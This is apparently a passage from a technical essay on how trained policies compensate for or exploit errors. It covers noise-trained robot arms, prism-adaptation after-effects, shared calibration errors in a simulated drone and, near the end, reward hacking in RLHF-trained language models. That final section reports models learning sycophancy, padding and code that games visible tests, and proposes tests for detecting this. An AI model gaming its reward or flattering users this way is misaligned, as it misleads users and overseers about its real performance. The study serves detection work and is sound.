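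This is the reliability ratio with V in place of Var(W), but errors-in-variables theory doesn't predict how accurate a network's anchor will be. Malili first estimated V by fitting a linear model to the demonstrations. That model's error was about 30 mm, which gives α = 900 / (900 + 144) = 0.86 for 12 mm of noise, far above the policies' 0.23. Across seven noise conditions on Square, this classical formula ranked the policies in roughly the right order but was off by 0.245 on average, more than the limit of 0.15 that Malili had set in advance.

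Malili then worked backwards, taking V from a trained policy's own behaviour:

V = s² · α / (1 − α).

An α of 0.23 at 12 mm implies an anchor error of about 6.5 mm. If V stays the same, the formula predicts the sensitivity at other noise levels without further fitting. For example, doubling the noise divides α / (1 − α) by four, which lowers α from 0.23 to about 0.07.

Malili made ten such predictions and wrote each one to a timestamped file before training the policies that would test it.

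| Task and policy | Noise (mm) | Classical prediction | Predicted from the policy's own V | Measured α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square, MLP | 6 | 0.959 | 0.849 | 0.841 |
| Square, MLP | 24 | 0.597 | 0.295 | 0.315 |
| Square, diffusion | 6 | 0.960 | 0.525 | 0.431 |
| Square, diffusion | 24 | 0.598 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
| Can, MLP | 6 | 0.941 | 0.849 | 0.814 |
| Can, MLP | 24 | 0.551 | 0.349 | 0.389 |
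| Can, diffusion | 6 | 0.946 | 0.542 | 0.527 |
| Can, diffusion | 9 | 0.888 | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| Can, diffusion | 18 | 0.683 | 0.133 | 0.137 |
| Can, diffusion | 24 | 0.564 | 0.082 | 0.087 |

The predictions were off by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.37 for the classical formula. All ten fell within the tolerance set in advance, which was 0.10 for nine and 0.05 for the other. The classical formula depends only on the data, so it predicts nearly the same α for both kinds of network, but the networks' measured α differed by a factor of three at 24 mm on Square.

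The comparison slightly favors the new formula, because it started from a measurement of a trained policy and the classical formula didn't. Malili also notes that the tests weren't designed to distinguish the formula from other smooth curves through the same starting point. The measured α was always slightly above the prediction at 24 mm and slightly below it at 6 mm. Malili suggests this is because V varies from state to state, so using an average makes the predicted curve too steep. Predicting state by state removed most of these misses for the MLPs, but the explanation narrowly failed its test for the diffusion policies.

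The policies seem to rely on the anchor as much as they do partly because of overfitting. MLPs trained with 12 mm of noise had an α of 0.60 after 200 demonstrations, 0.50 after 100 and 0.36 after 50. With fewer demonstrations, a network can fit the link between arm and object more closely than that link holds in new cases, and so give the reading too little weight. In the diffusion policies, the anchor's real error was 1.03 times the error implied by its weight on training states and 1.27 times on new object placements. The second figure depends heavily on two extreme estimates, and leaving them out raises it to 1.52.

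Sensitivity can therefore be low partly because the policy makes a sensible allowance for noise, partly because another input provides real information, and partly because the policy relies too heavily on that information. The ratio α doesn't separate these causes.

### An anchor or an exaggerated idea of the noise?

A policy with no anchor could show the same α. Suppose it shrinks every reading towards the object's average position μ, as the best rule for noisy readings does, but acts as if the noise were much larger than it is. Its estimate is μ + α(Y − μ), which changes with the reading Y at the same rate as m + α(Y − m), so measuring sensitivity can't distinguish the two policies.

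Perfect readings can. If Y = W, the error of the anchored policy's estimate is −(1 − α)(W − m), which is small whenever the anchor m is close to the true position. The other policy's error is −(1 − α)(W − μ), which grows as the object moves away from its average position. Malili defined the bias as the slope of this error against W − μ. For a policy that exaggerates the noise,

bias = −(1 − α).

For a policy whose anchor is the average object position given the arm's state,

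bias = −(1 − α) · V / Var(W) = −α · s² / Var(W).

On Can, the diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise had an α of about 0.25. If the can were 100 mm from its average position and the reading were exactly right, a policy that exaggerated the noise would act as if the can were 75 mm closer to the average. The measured bias was −0.003 or −0.004, depending on the direction, or less than half a millimetre in this example. Across both tasks and both kinds of network, the biases ranged from −0.003 to −0.052, whereas a policy that exaggerated the noise would have had a bias of −0.37 to −0.75.

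The result rules out exaggerated noise much more firmly than it confirms the anchor formula. Malili first registered a formula with the wrong variance, so the MLP test on Can got an intermediate verdict. Malili found the correct formula from those data and registered it before testing the diffusion policies on Can, where it held. But it predicted biases so close to zero that the test couldn't distinguish them from zero. For the diffusion policies on Square, the corrected formula gives −0.031 and the measured bias was −0.008. An anchor whose errors were unrelated to the object's position would also produce no bias.

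### Why recorded inputs mislead

These measurements were open loop, so a human demonstrator who could see the object had put the arm in each recorded state. The arm's state therefore gave independent evidence of the object's position. A 10 mm error in the reading moved the estimate of a policy with α = 0.25 by only 2.5 mm.

In closed loop, the policy moves the arm itself. Suppose every reading is 10 mm too far to the right. The policy first steers towards a point 2.5 mm to the right of the object. The arm's state is now evidence that the object is there, so the anchor moves too. If, as a simplification, each new anchor equals the last estimate, the next three estimates are off by 4.4 mm, 5.8 mm and 6.8 mm, and the tenth is off by 9.4 mm. The anchor moves towards the reading only because earlier readings moved the arm. De Haan and colleagues' driving network, which learned to brake when its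 own brake light was on, failed for a similar reason.

Malili also gives an argument that doesn't depend on this simplification. Until the gripper touches something, a reading that is 10 mm too far to the right gives the policy exactly the inputs it would receive if the object really were 10 mm to the right. A memoryless policy must therefore make the same arm movements in both halves of the conflict test. A competent policy follows a real displacement almost completely, so it should follow a persistent false one just as closely, whatever its open-loop α.

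To test this, Malili ran 24 noise-trained policies on the tasks with readings shifted by 10 mm and measured how far the gripper's position at its first attempt to close shifted as a result. All 24 followed the offset more than α would suggest, and for 22 of them the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above α. The registered verdict used only the 15 policies that were competent enough at the task and had an α far enough below 1 for the test to be informative. By the criterion set in advance, eight of these followed the offset fully and seven partly, and none kept its open-loop protection. One of the seven, a diffusion policy on Square, had an interval wide enough to include α. Malili had predicted that every policy would follow the offset fully, so the verdict was "mixed".

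In the other half of the conflict test, Malili moved the real object by 10 mm and left the readings accurate. The MLPs responded almost as they had to the false shift, with a correlation of 0.94 across 16 policies. The three MLPs that followed the false shift only partly also followed the real object only 60–81% of the way. They were slow to respond to any movement of the object, so their partial response to false readings isn't evidence of protection. Malili made this comparison after seeing the first results and didn't run it for the diffusion policies, so four diffusion policies may have kept some real protection.

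Two other predictions about closed-loop behaviour also had mixed results. Under larger offsets (20 mm on Square and 40 mm on Can), training with noise raised success by 0 to 20 percentage points, which Malili judged too little to count as protection. Malili also expected the anchor to help average out noise that changes from frame to frame, but policies trained on perfect readings already did this, probably because they carry out eight movements for each decision.

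The discount came with a cost. The table shows how often diffusion policies completed the Can task with perfect readings.

| Training noise (mm) | Open-loop α | Success with perfect readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 | 0.09 | 22% |

On Square, success fell from 82% without training noise to 70% with 6 mm of noise and 43% with either 12 or 24 mm. The relation was weak for the MLPs.

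The 9 mm and 18 mm rows come from a separate test. Before running those policies, Malili used their measured α to predict success rates of 76.0% and 40.2%, and the actual rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. But a curve based only on the amount of training noise would have predicted 74.7% and 39.7%, so the test doesn't show that a low α causes the failures.

Stale compensation doesn't fully explain these policies' lower performance with perfect readings. If they were only allowing for noise that was no longer there, noisy readings should have restored their performance. But with 12 mm of noise in the readings, the policies trained at 9 mm succeeded 73% of the time and those trained at 18 mm succeeded 45% of the time, close to their results with perfect readings. No group of noise-trained diffusion policies did better on average than the clean policy at this noise level, even though they looked more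 robust in open loop. Noise training did help the MLPs on Square, by 17 to 30 points.

The evidence comes from simulation, with artificial Gaussian noise and two training runs per configuration. Each policy's success rate rests on 30 to 60 attempts. The policies received a list of coordinates instead of camera images, and real perception errors depend on viewpoint and on what blocks the view. The source is a single-author preprint, and Malili states that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the text and code under the author's direction. The formula also fails along one axis on Square, where it should be easy to apply. The nut's position hardly varied along that axis, so a well-calibrated policy would have almost ignored the reading, with an α of at most 0.05, but the diffusion policies had an α of 0.37.

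### After-effects

A shift test has to last longer if the policy adapts during the test. Suppose a robot with an accurate estimator brakes at a reading of 10 m, then uses a short-range sensor to check how close it came to the wall. An engineer adds 2 m to every reading. At first the robot brakes 2 m late, at a true distance of 8 m, but over several runs it learns to brake at a reading of 12 m. Someone who first observed the robot at this point would see it braking at the correct distance. When the engineer removes the offset, the robot shows an after-effect, the opposite error: it brakes 2 m early, at 12 m, until it relearns the old rule. A robot with a fixed rule would immediately brake at 10 m again.

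Psychologists have used this test on people since the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz introduced prism adaptation. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Participants point at targets, first normally and then through glasses that shift their view, for example by 10° to the right. They miss to the right at first but soon regain their normal accuracy. When they take the glasses off, they miss to the left. Experimenters often hide where the finger lands when they measure this error, because participants correct themselves quickly if they can see it.

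The after-effect's shape can be as informative as its direction. In some experiments, a robotic handle pushes the moving hand sideways with a force that depends on the hand's speed. According to *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* (2022), standard models predict that the hand's path after the force stops will nearly mirror its path when the force began. Mere confusion at the change would be unlikely to produce that path. However, the strength and shape of after-effects may also depend on how the experimenter introduced the disturbance.

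People can also compensate without a lasting after-effect. Petitet and colleagues give the example of a marksman whose telescopic sight makes him miss by 10° to the right. He can realign the sight or aim 10° to the left. If he only changed his aim, he can stop compensating as soon as he knows that someone has repaired the sight. Researchers have traditionally attributed the fast early correction in prism experiments to deliberate re-aiming, and most of the after-effect to a slower realignment of vision with the felt position of the body. *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation* also treats the after-effect as probably automatic.

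This would explain why after-effects are usually smaller than the shift people have overcome. *Visuomotor adaptation needs a validation of prediction error by feedback error* reports after-effects averaging 33.5% of the prism's shift, or 43% in the first few trials, and an earlier study found 40–80%. *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation* reports about 28–37%. A robot with a small after-effect could therefore still have compensated for a large part of the offset.

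The length of exposure matters even after performance has stopped improving. Petitet and colleagues describe a model in which several learning systems share the correction. From one trial to the next, each system keeps a fraction A of its correction and adds a fraction B of the latest error. A fast system has a large B and a small A, so it learns and forgets quickly, while slower systems have a smaller B and a larger A. In simulations, the after-effect faded quickly when the prisms came off after 30 trials, because the fast system held most of the correction. After 500 trials, long after pointing accuracy had levelled off, the slowest system held most of it and the after-effect was very stable. An engineer who tests a policy for after-effects should therefore keep the offset in place long after the behaviour recovers.

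The policy also needs access to the signal it learns from. The first of the two studies on after-effect size found no significant after-effect when participants received no feedback on their error at the end of the movement. Different signals can produce similar changes in movement but different beliefs about the body. *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* compared people who learned from seeing their errors with people who learned from reward alone. Both groups changed their movements by similar amounts. When asked where their hand was, those who saw their errors placed it 8.8° away from where they had before the training, while those who learned from reward showed no significant change.

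### An after-effect in a trained network

Artificial networks can also show after-effects. In *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning*, Feulner, Perich and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself, to move a simulated hand. The network received its position error 120 milliseconds late, about the same delay as in the visual system. The researchers then rotated the network's output by 30°. On the first attempts, the hand set off in the wrong direction and curved back towards the target once the error signal arrived.

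Feulner and colleagues let the network learn from one attempt to the next by adjusting its internal connections according to the error signal each unit received. The hand gradually began to set off in the right direction. When they removed the rotation, the hand erred in the opposite direction and then recovered, much as monkeys did on the same task.

Feulner and colleagues also argued that the network had directly changed its control policy, the mapping from targets to movements, rather than updating an internal model that predicts the results of its movements. To show this, they let networks adapt to a rotation of 45°, the angle between neighbouring targets. When the networks then received the signal for one target, they moved the hand towards the next. But any system that had cancelled the rotation would do the same, including one that had updated an internal model and planned with it,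 so the reaches show that the mapping changed but not how. The network's design is better evidence for their argument because it contained no separate predictive model, although they found signs that one had formed implicitly during the original training.

A network can also adapt without any change to its connections. Weinstein and Botvinick (2017), in *Structure Learning in Motor Control*, trained a recurrent network to predict how a simulated arm would move under many different rotations, and then froze its connections. A planner used the predictions to choose movements, and the arm's aim improved over five reaches under a 60° rotation because the network had stored information about the rotation in its running memory. A policy may therefore keep adapting after its training ends. If an after-effect disappears when an engineer clears the policy's memory, the memory was holding the correction.

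### Errors in the body and errors in the world

An after-effect shows that a correction has outlasted its cause, but not what the correction was for. *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Kording, 2008) introduces the problem with a stone that lands closer than the thrower expected. The stone may be heavy, or the thrower's arm may be weak, and either way the thrower should throw harder next time. If the stone is heavy, the thrower should throw it harder with either arm, but throw other stones as before. If the arm is weak, the thrower should throw every stone harder with that arm, but not with the other.

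Their model of the nervous system assigns each error to the body or the world according to how uncertain it is about each. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as noisy measurements arrive:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed movement − predicted movement).

The gain K is larger for properties that are more uncertain and better able to explain the error. Take a simplified case in which the body and the world could each explain an error equally well, and the measurements are exact. If their properties vary with standard deviations σ_body and σ_world, the share of the error assigned to the world is

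σ_world² / (σ_body² + σ_world²).

Berniker and Kording set σ_world / σ_body to 0.4, treating the body as more variable than the world. In the simplified case, this ratio assigns 14% of the error to the world and 86% to the body.

This division of errors between the body and the world predicts how a correction will carry over to new situations. In one earlier experiment, people learned to reach accurately in a rotating room, where the rotation pushes a moving arm sideways. When the room stopped and they switched to the other arm, their reaches were nearly straight but slightly off in direction. In the model, only the small correction assigned to the world transfers to the other arm, not the large one assigned to the first arm. The model's paths differed from the measured ones by 3.8 mm, compared with 10.0 mm if it assigned all errors to the world and 16.7 mm if it assigned them all to the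 body. For an experiment with a weight strapped to the arm, the model did only slightly better than a world-only model, with a difference of 16.5 mm compared with 17.3 mm.

These fits are less impressive than they look, because Berniker and Kording chose the ratio of 0.4 to match the experiments. They also had to make the simulated room spin five times as fast as the real one and the simulated weight five times as heavy.

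Another experiment tested the division more directly. People adapted to a robotic handle that pushed their hand, then reached with and without it. After-effects persisted even when they let go. The model produces smaller after-effects without the handle because it drops what it has learned about the world and keeps what it has learned about the arm. When Berniker and Kording gave the model two sets of estimates, one for ordinary reaching and one for reaching against the force, it switched back to the ordinary set soon after the force stopped, and the after-effects faded faster. A policy that recognises familiar conditions might therefore show only a brief after-effect even if it has learned a complete correction.

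An engineer can use the same approach to find out which fault an adaptive robot has learned to correct for. Suppose the robot stops 2 m too close to a wall at full speed and learns to brake 2 m earlier. It may be correcting for an estimator that reads 2 m too long, or for weak brakes that add 2 m to its stopping distance. The engineer can distinguish the two by testing the robot at half speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot correcting for weak brakes will brake only 0.5 m earlier, while one correcting for the estimator will still brake 2 m earlier.

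## What changes when several components share the same error?

Shifting one component's input while keeping the rest of the system fixed shows how that component responds. But several components often use the same value, so an error in that value makes them all wrong, and their errors may cancel.

Suppose a warehouse robot maps the building by driving around and counting the turns of its wheels. Later, its navigator follows the map and also counts wheel turns to measure distance. Both convert turns into metres using the same wheel radius, which someone entered 10% too large. The map therefore puts a charging dock 22 m down an aisle when it is really 20 m away. The navigator drives until it has counted 22 m, which is really 20 m, and stops at the dock.

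An engineer who tests only the mapper will find that it overestimates every distance, and may replace it with a mapper that measures the building by laser. The new map puts the dock at 20 m, but the navigator still uses the wrong radius and stops after 18.2 m. If the engineer instead keeps the old map and corrects the radius in the navigator, the robot tries to drive 22 m and hits the dock. The robot works again only if the engineer corrects both the map and the radius.

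### Errors that cancel and errors that add

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation*, use this kind of cancellation deliberately on a real robot. One arm carries a camera while the other picks up small objects. An error e in the camera's assumed position shifts the apparent location of everything it sees by the same amount. The robot therefore steers by the difference between the target's position and the gripper's, both taken from the same image:

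(target + e) − (gripper + e) = target − gripper.

With a 30 mm error in the camera's assumed position, the robot still succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 30% for a version that worked out the two positions separately. An error in the camera's assumed angle doesn't cancel, but its effect shrinks as the gripper approaches the target.

A shared error helps here because the robot subtracts one position from the other. If two errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

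σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

and the variance of their sum is the same with a plus sign before the last term. A positive correlation therefore makes a difference more accurate and a sum less accurate.

*Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) reports how correlated errors affected a robot that combines two modules' estimates. Each module reported the same uncertainty in every experiment and only the dependence between their errors changed, so testing each module separately couldn't have revealed the effects on the robot. When the errors were positively correlated and the planner ignored this, collisions rose from 8.7 to 39.7 per 10,000 trials. When they were negatively correlated, collisions fell to 1.7, but the robot became too cautious and its average stopping time rose from 6.74 to 10.89 steps.

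A shared error can also cause a safety check to miss a hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock, making an obstacle seem farther from the planned path than it is. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate may accept the path, but a proximity sensor on a different mount might stop the robot in time.

### A drone that infers the wind

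In *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a repair that works for one component still works when other components share the error. They simulated a quadrotor drone flying to a goal through cluttered rooms and corridors. A planner considered 512 action sequences at a time. A learned predictor forecast where each would take the drone over the next second, and the planner scored the forecasts for progress, speed and risk of collision.

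The predictor needs the drone's mass, its thrust strength and the wind as inputs. Mass and thrust come from a calibration. The drone has no wind sensor, so a second network, the wind estimator, infers the wind from the last 0.6 seconds of movements and actions. The estimator also uses the mass and thrust calibration, so a calibration error reaches the predictor both directly and through the wind estimate.

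Min and colleagues changed the inputs in three ways without changing the networks' weights or the physical drone. Corruption gives a component a wrong value. Erasure replaces an input with a fixed default, such as zero wind, while the simulated wind keeps blowing. Freezing holds an input at its value from a certain moment, which tests whether later updates matter. In strong wind with obstacles, erasing the wind input reduced successful flights from 65 to 39 out of 100. In strong wind without obstacles, freezing an earlier version of the wind estimate after one second reduced successful flights from 97 to 59.

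In this test, a calibration error of e multiplies the supplied mass by 1 + e and the supplied thrust by 1 − e. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the acceleration from thrust implied by the predictor's inputs changes by a factor of (1 − e)/(1 + e). For e = 0.1, the factor is 0.9/1.1, which makes the acceleration about 18% too low. The test is severe because the two errors have opposite signs. If both values were 10% too high, the errors would cancel and the acceleration would be right.

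Each condition used the same 100 scenes, with the same starting positions and wind. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 0.5 m of the goal in 12 seconds without touching anything. Pairing the flights by scene matters because most scenes are too easy or too hard to distinguish the conditions. In one comparison of eight versions of the system, all eight succeeded in 63 scenes and all eight failed in 23, so every difference came from the other 14.

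### Making the predictor tolerate errors

Min and colleagues first tested two predictors without wind, so only the direct route mattered. One adds learned corrections to a simple physical model of the drone, and the other learns the motion without that model. The researchers also trained a version of each to tolerate calibration errors. This uncertainty training multiplies the mass and thrust inputs by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 but doesn't change the motion the predictor has to predict. The table gives successful flights out of 100, averaged over three training runs.

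| Predictor | e = −0.1 | Correct calibration | e = +0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics-based | 18 | 69 | 8 |
| Physics-based, with uncertainty training | 68 | 68 | 65 |
| Fully learned | 66 | 70 | 29 |
| Fully learned, with uncertainty training | 68 | 68 | 69 |

Uncertainty training made the predictors rely less on the calibration, much as Malili's robot arms learned to rely less on noisy object positions. A calibration error of +0.1 moved the physics-based predictor's forecast by about 62 cm before this training and by only 9 cm afterwards. Shuffling the drone's recent history moved the forecast by 2 cm before training and 15 cm afterwards, so the predictor had begun to rely on recent motion instead.

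However, a larger response to an input doesn't mean that the input helps the drone fly. With e = +0.1, Min and colleagues froze the predictor's summary of the recent history after the first plan, while the drone continued to receive its current position and speed. The drone still succeeded in 67 scenes, the same number as before.

A smaller prediction error also did not reliably mean more successes. The physics-based predictor's median error was 61.0 cm with e = +0.1 and 74.7 cm with e = −0.1, but in the same training run it succeeded in 8 scenes with e = +0.1 and 17 with e = −0.1. With correct calibration, four predictors had median errors from 2.6 to 32.8 cm, yet each succeeded in 68 or 69 scenes.

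Uncertainty training can make a system worse when its inputs are correct. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained across widely different conditions may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave too cautiously in ordinary ones. With the physics-based predictor, uncertainty training reduced success by an average of only one flight in 100, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. But when Min and colleagues kept the calibration correct and added noise and delay to the drone's measurements of its own motion, the trained version succeeded in 66 scenes and the untrained one in 73. The untrained version succeeded in all seven scenes where the outcomes differed, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

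### A repair that helps alone and hurts in company

The wind estimator uses the same calibration, so it seems natural to give it uncertainty training too. Min and colleagues compared a standard estimator with an uncertainty-trained one in the strongest wind, with obstacles. They applied the calibration error to the estimator alone in one condition and to both the estimator and the predictor in another. They used a predictor that takes wind as an input and had no uncertainty training.

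| Wind estimator | Correct calibration | Error in the estimator only | Error in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 67.0% | 49.3% | 67.0% |
| With uncertainty training | 57.3% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Disturbance observer | 66% | 44% | 63% |

When only the estimator had the calibration error, uncertainty training raised success from 49.3% to 56.0%, so someone who tested only that case would choose it. But in a drone with a single calibration, both components receive the error. The standard estimator then does as well as it does with correct calibration, and uncertainty training lowers success by 11 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 17.3). This reversal occurred in all three training runs.

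The evidence for a reversal is weaker when the error has the opposite sign. In a check with one training run and e = −0.1, the standard estimator succeeded in 56 scenes when it alone had the error and in 60 when both components had it. The uncertainty-trained estimator succeeded in 59 and 52, respectively. These results follow the same pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant. The standard estimator's 60 successes with the shared error were also fewer than the 68 it had with correct calibration.

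### Why the wind estimate absorbs the error

The disturbance observer in the table is a simple formula with no learning, which makes the cancellation easier to follow. Let a_obs be the drone's observed acceleration, and let a₀ be the acceleration that thrust, gravity and drag should produce according to the calibration. The observer attributes the difference to the wind:

wind's contribution = a_obs − a₀.

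The predictor adds the wind's contribution to its own calculation of a₀. If it uses the same calibration, it gets

a₀ + (a_obs − a₀) = a_obs.

The sum is the observed acceleration, however wrong a₀ is.

In a numerical example with only vertical motion and no drag, we round gravity to 10 m/s² and treat the wind as the acceleration it causes. Thrust accelerates the drone upwards at 11 m/s² and the wind accelerates it downwards at 0.5 m/s², so its actual acceleration is 11 − 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 m/s² upwards. With e = 0.1, the calibration implies a thrust of 9 m/s², so a₀ is −1 m/s². The observer therefore estimates the wind's acceleration as 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 m/s² upwards, which is wrong by 2 m/s² and in the wrong direction.

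A predictor with the same calibration error as the observer computes −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 m/s², which is correct. A predictor with the right calibration computes 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 m/s², which is 2 m/s² too high. If a perfect wind estimator replaced the observer but the predictor kept its error, the result would be −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 m/s², which is 2 m/s² too low. An estimator trained to ignore calibration errors moves the system towards this last case.

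Min and colleagues checked whether the learned estimators behave this way. They took 1,461 recorded stretches of flight, added each wind estimate to the physical model's acceleration, and compared the sum with its value for the true wind and calibration. The table gives the typical error in m/s².

| Wind estimator | Correct calibration | Error in the estimator only | Error in the predictor only | Error in both |
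| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1.10 | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| With uncertainty training | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| Disturbance observer | 0.54 | 2.32 | 2.08 | 0.53 |

For the standard estimator, an error in either the estimator or the physical model alone nearly doubles the total error, but the same error in both brings it back to normal. The wind estimate hardly improves. Its contribution to the acceleration is off by 1.93 m/s² when only the estimator has the error and by 1.83 m/s² when both do. The total is accurate in the second case because the physical model is wrong in the opposite direction.

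The standard estimator learned to infer wind from motion that the calibration doesn't explain, and this happens to absorb calibration errors as well. The disturbance observer does the same without any training. The estimator never trained on wrong calibration, so it didn't learn to compensate for calibration errors. In terms of the three questions about compensation, the system cancels the error, but the error played no part in how the behaviour arose.

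Other drones infer wind in a similar way. Folk (2026), in *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, gives a formula for horizontal wind under a simple model of drag:

wind = (m / c) × acceleration + ground speed,

where m is the drone's mass and c its drag coefficient. For a 30-gram drone with a drag coefficient of 0.01 N·s/m, m/c is 3 seconds, so an acceleration of 1 m/s² implies that the wind is 3 m/s faster than the drone. If the assumed mass is 10% too high, the formula gives 3.3 m/s.

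Control engineers often want an estimate to absorb errors like this. In *Offset-free Nonlinear MPC with Koopman-based Surrogate Models* (2025), the controller adds an estimated disturbance to its model to compensate for the model's errors. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) explains that such a term is needed to remove a lasting gap between the target and the result when the model doesn't match the real system. The disturbance estimator in *The MRS UAV System* (2020), a control system for drones, doesn't require the drone's mass and estimates the error in the assumed mass along with other disturbances. These estimates would be inaccurate as measurements of the wind, but they could still serve the controller well.

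The cancellation is exact only when the drone estimates the wind. In the numerical example, the false wind offsets an error of 2 m/s² at a thrust of 11 m/s². If the planner evaluates halving the thrust to 5.5 m/s², the calibration implies 4.5 m/s², an error of only 1 m/s². The false wind still adds 2 m/s², so the forecast is 1 m/s² too high.

This may help to explain why Min and colleagues detected no reduction in the learned predictor's error over the full second when both components shared the fault, compared with when only the estimator had it. The acceleration results therefore show how the errors could cancel, but they don't establish that the full forecasts improved or that this cancellation is why the drone flew better.

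### How common must the fault be?

The estimator's uncertainty training costs 9.7 points of success when the calibration is correct, so even against an isolated error it is worthwhile only if the error is common enough. Let Δ₀ be the change in success with correct inputs, Δ_f the change with faulty inputs, and p the share of flights with the fault. The average change is

(1 − p)Δ₀ + pΔ_f.

If the training hurts with correct inputs and helps with faulty ones, it breaks even at

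p* = −Δ₀ / (Δ_f − Δ₀).

When only the estimator has the error, uncertainty training of the estimator lowers success by 9.7 points without the fault (Δ₀) and raises it by 6.7 points with the fault (Δ_f). The training would therefore raise overall success only if more than 59% of flights had the fault (p* = 9.7/16.4, 95% confidence interval 33% to 80%). The two predictors lost about one point with correct inputs and gained 57.3 and 40.0 points under the error, so their break-even shares are 2% and 3%. When the estimator and predictor share the error, uncertainty training of the estimator lowers success with or without the fault, so it has no break-even point.

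Suppose every drone in a fleet has a calibration error of +0.1, but the error reaches only the estimator in a share q of them and also reaches other components in the rest. The training then changes success by 6.7q − 11.0(1 − q) points on average, so it helps only if q is above 62%. This threshold applies to errors of one size and sign, and Min and colleagues chose that size as a stress test rather than from a survey of real drones.

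### Tracing the users of a shared value

These results also make the replacement test harder to interpret. Suppose a drone with the standard estimator and a shared calibration error succeeds in 67.0% of flights. If an engineer corrects the calibration only in the predictor, success falls to 49.3%, because the drone uses the value in two places and one is still wrong. The engineer may wrongly conclude that the predictor had learned to compensate for the old values. Correcting the calibration at its source brings success back to 67.0% without retraining anything. Wu and colleagues describe a similar loss when one of two cancelling errors disappears. A conflict test can mislead in the same way if it shifts only one component's copy of a reading.

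A single component may also use a value more than once. In Min and colleagues' physics-based predictor, the mass rescales the thrust that the network receives and is also used separately in the physical model. Min and colleagues changed the mass everywhere it was used, because changing it in only one place would have created a mismatch that no real calibration error produces.

For a new system, the researchers recommend first testing the uncertain values that the most components use, then those whose realistic errors change the predictions most. The engineer should corrupt each value at the repaired component, then at the shared source, and compare the repaired and original versions each time. The researchers flew only one type of drone, with one planner, in one simulator. The disturbance observer also had an unusual advantage because its drag formula had the same form as the simulator's.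 Other systems may not show the same reversal, but testing for it requires only one more set of flights. Before removing a distortion that looks useless in one component, an engineer should find every other component that uses the same value and test them together.

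## Did the policy learn the task or the errors of its reward model or simulator?

The drone's calibration error was still present in flight, so an engineer could correct it and see how the flights changed. Errors in a reward model or simulator affect the policy during training, so there is usually no faulty component left to correct once the policy is deployed.

A policy usually exploits errors in its reward model or simulator rather than compensating for them. The braking robot learned to cancel its estimator's error because its training score depended on the true distance. If the score itself is wrong, cancelling the error would lower the policy's score. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that does so only because the score is wrong.

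### Comparing the proxy with an independent reward

To find out what a policy gained from training on a proxy reward, an engineer needs an independent reward. This is a second measure of the real goal that played no part in training and doesn't share the proxy's errors. If P is the proxy reward, G the real value of the behaviour and e the proxy's error, all on the same scale, then P = G + e, and over a training run

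change in average P = change in average G + change in average e.

Suppose the warehouse robot that prefers routes past glass raises its average score from 50 to 70 points during training. An engineer recomputes the scores using clearances from the building's floor plan, which shows the glass, and finds that they rose only from 50 to 56. Of the 20 points gained, 6 came from better driving and 14 came from the depth estimator's errors near glass. If the engineer had instead taken the clearances from a second depth camera that also measures through glass, the recomputed scores would have risen by the full 20 points.

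The divergence test tracks the proxy reward and an independent reward throughout training. If the proxy keeps rising while the independent reward levels off or falls, the later gains come from the proxy's errors. Researchers call this overoptimization (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023).

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots both curves for language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The study covers three known weaknesses of these scores, which can reward sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), needless length, and code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem.

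The curves for the proxy and true performance separated at different times. In the length task, true performance peaked early and then declined while the proxy kept rising. In the coding task, the curves separated earliest and most abruptly. In the sycophancy task, they rose together for a long time, so someone who stopped the test early would have found nothing wrong.

The answer also depends on the choice of independent measure. The table shows results for the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B before and after ordinary RLHF.

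| Task | Sign of exploitation | Measure of ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Sycophantic answers: 34.1% → 67.6% | Helpfulness score: 44.8 → 79.2 |
| Length | Average length in tokens: 142 → 341 | Overlap with reference summaries: 22.8 → 24.1 |
| Code | Solutions that game the tests: 3.8% → 56.9% | Solutions that pass hidden tests: 31.6% → 37.1% |

Every measure of ability improved while exploitation increased. The last row is hard to reconcile with the paper's curve for the coding task, where true performance falls below its starting level. The row and the curve may be based on different definitions of performance. In any case, a policy can learn both the task and the reward's errors in the same training run, so an engineer who checked only the hidden tests would have seen an improvement and missed the exploitation.

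### Unit tests that contradict the instructions

The divergence test works only once the two rewards separate. A conflict test separates them deliberately, using a task in which the real goal and the proxy require different behaviour. For coding models, the proxy is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its output.

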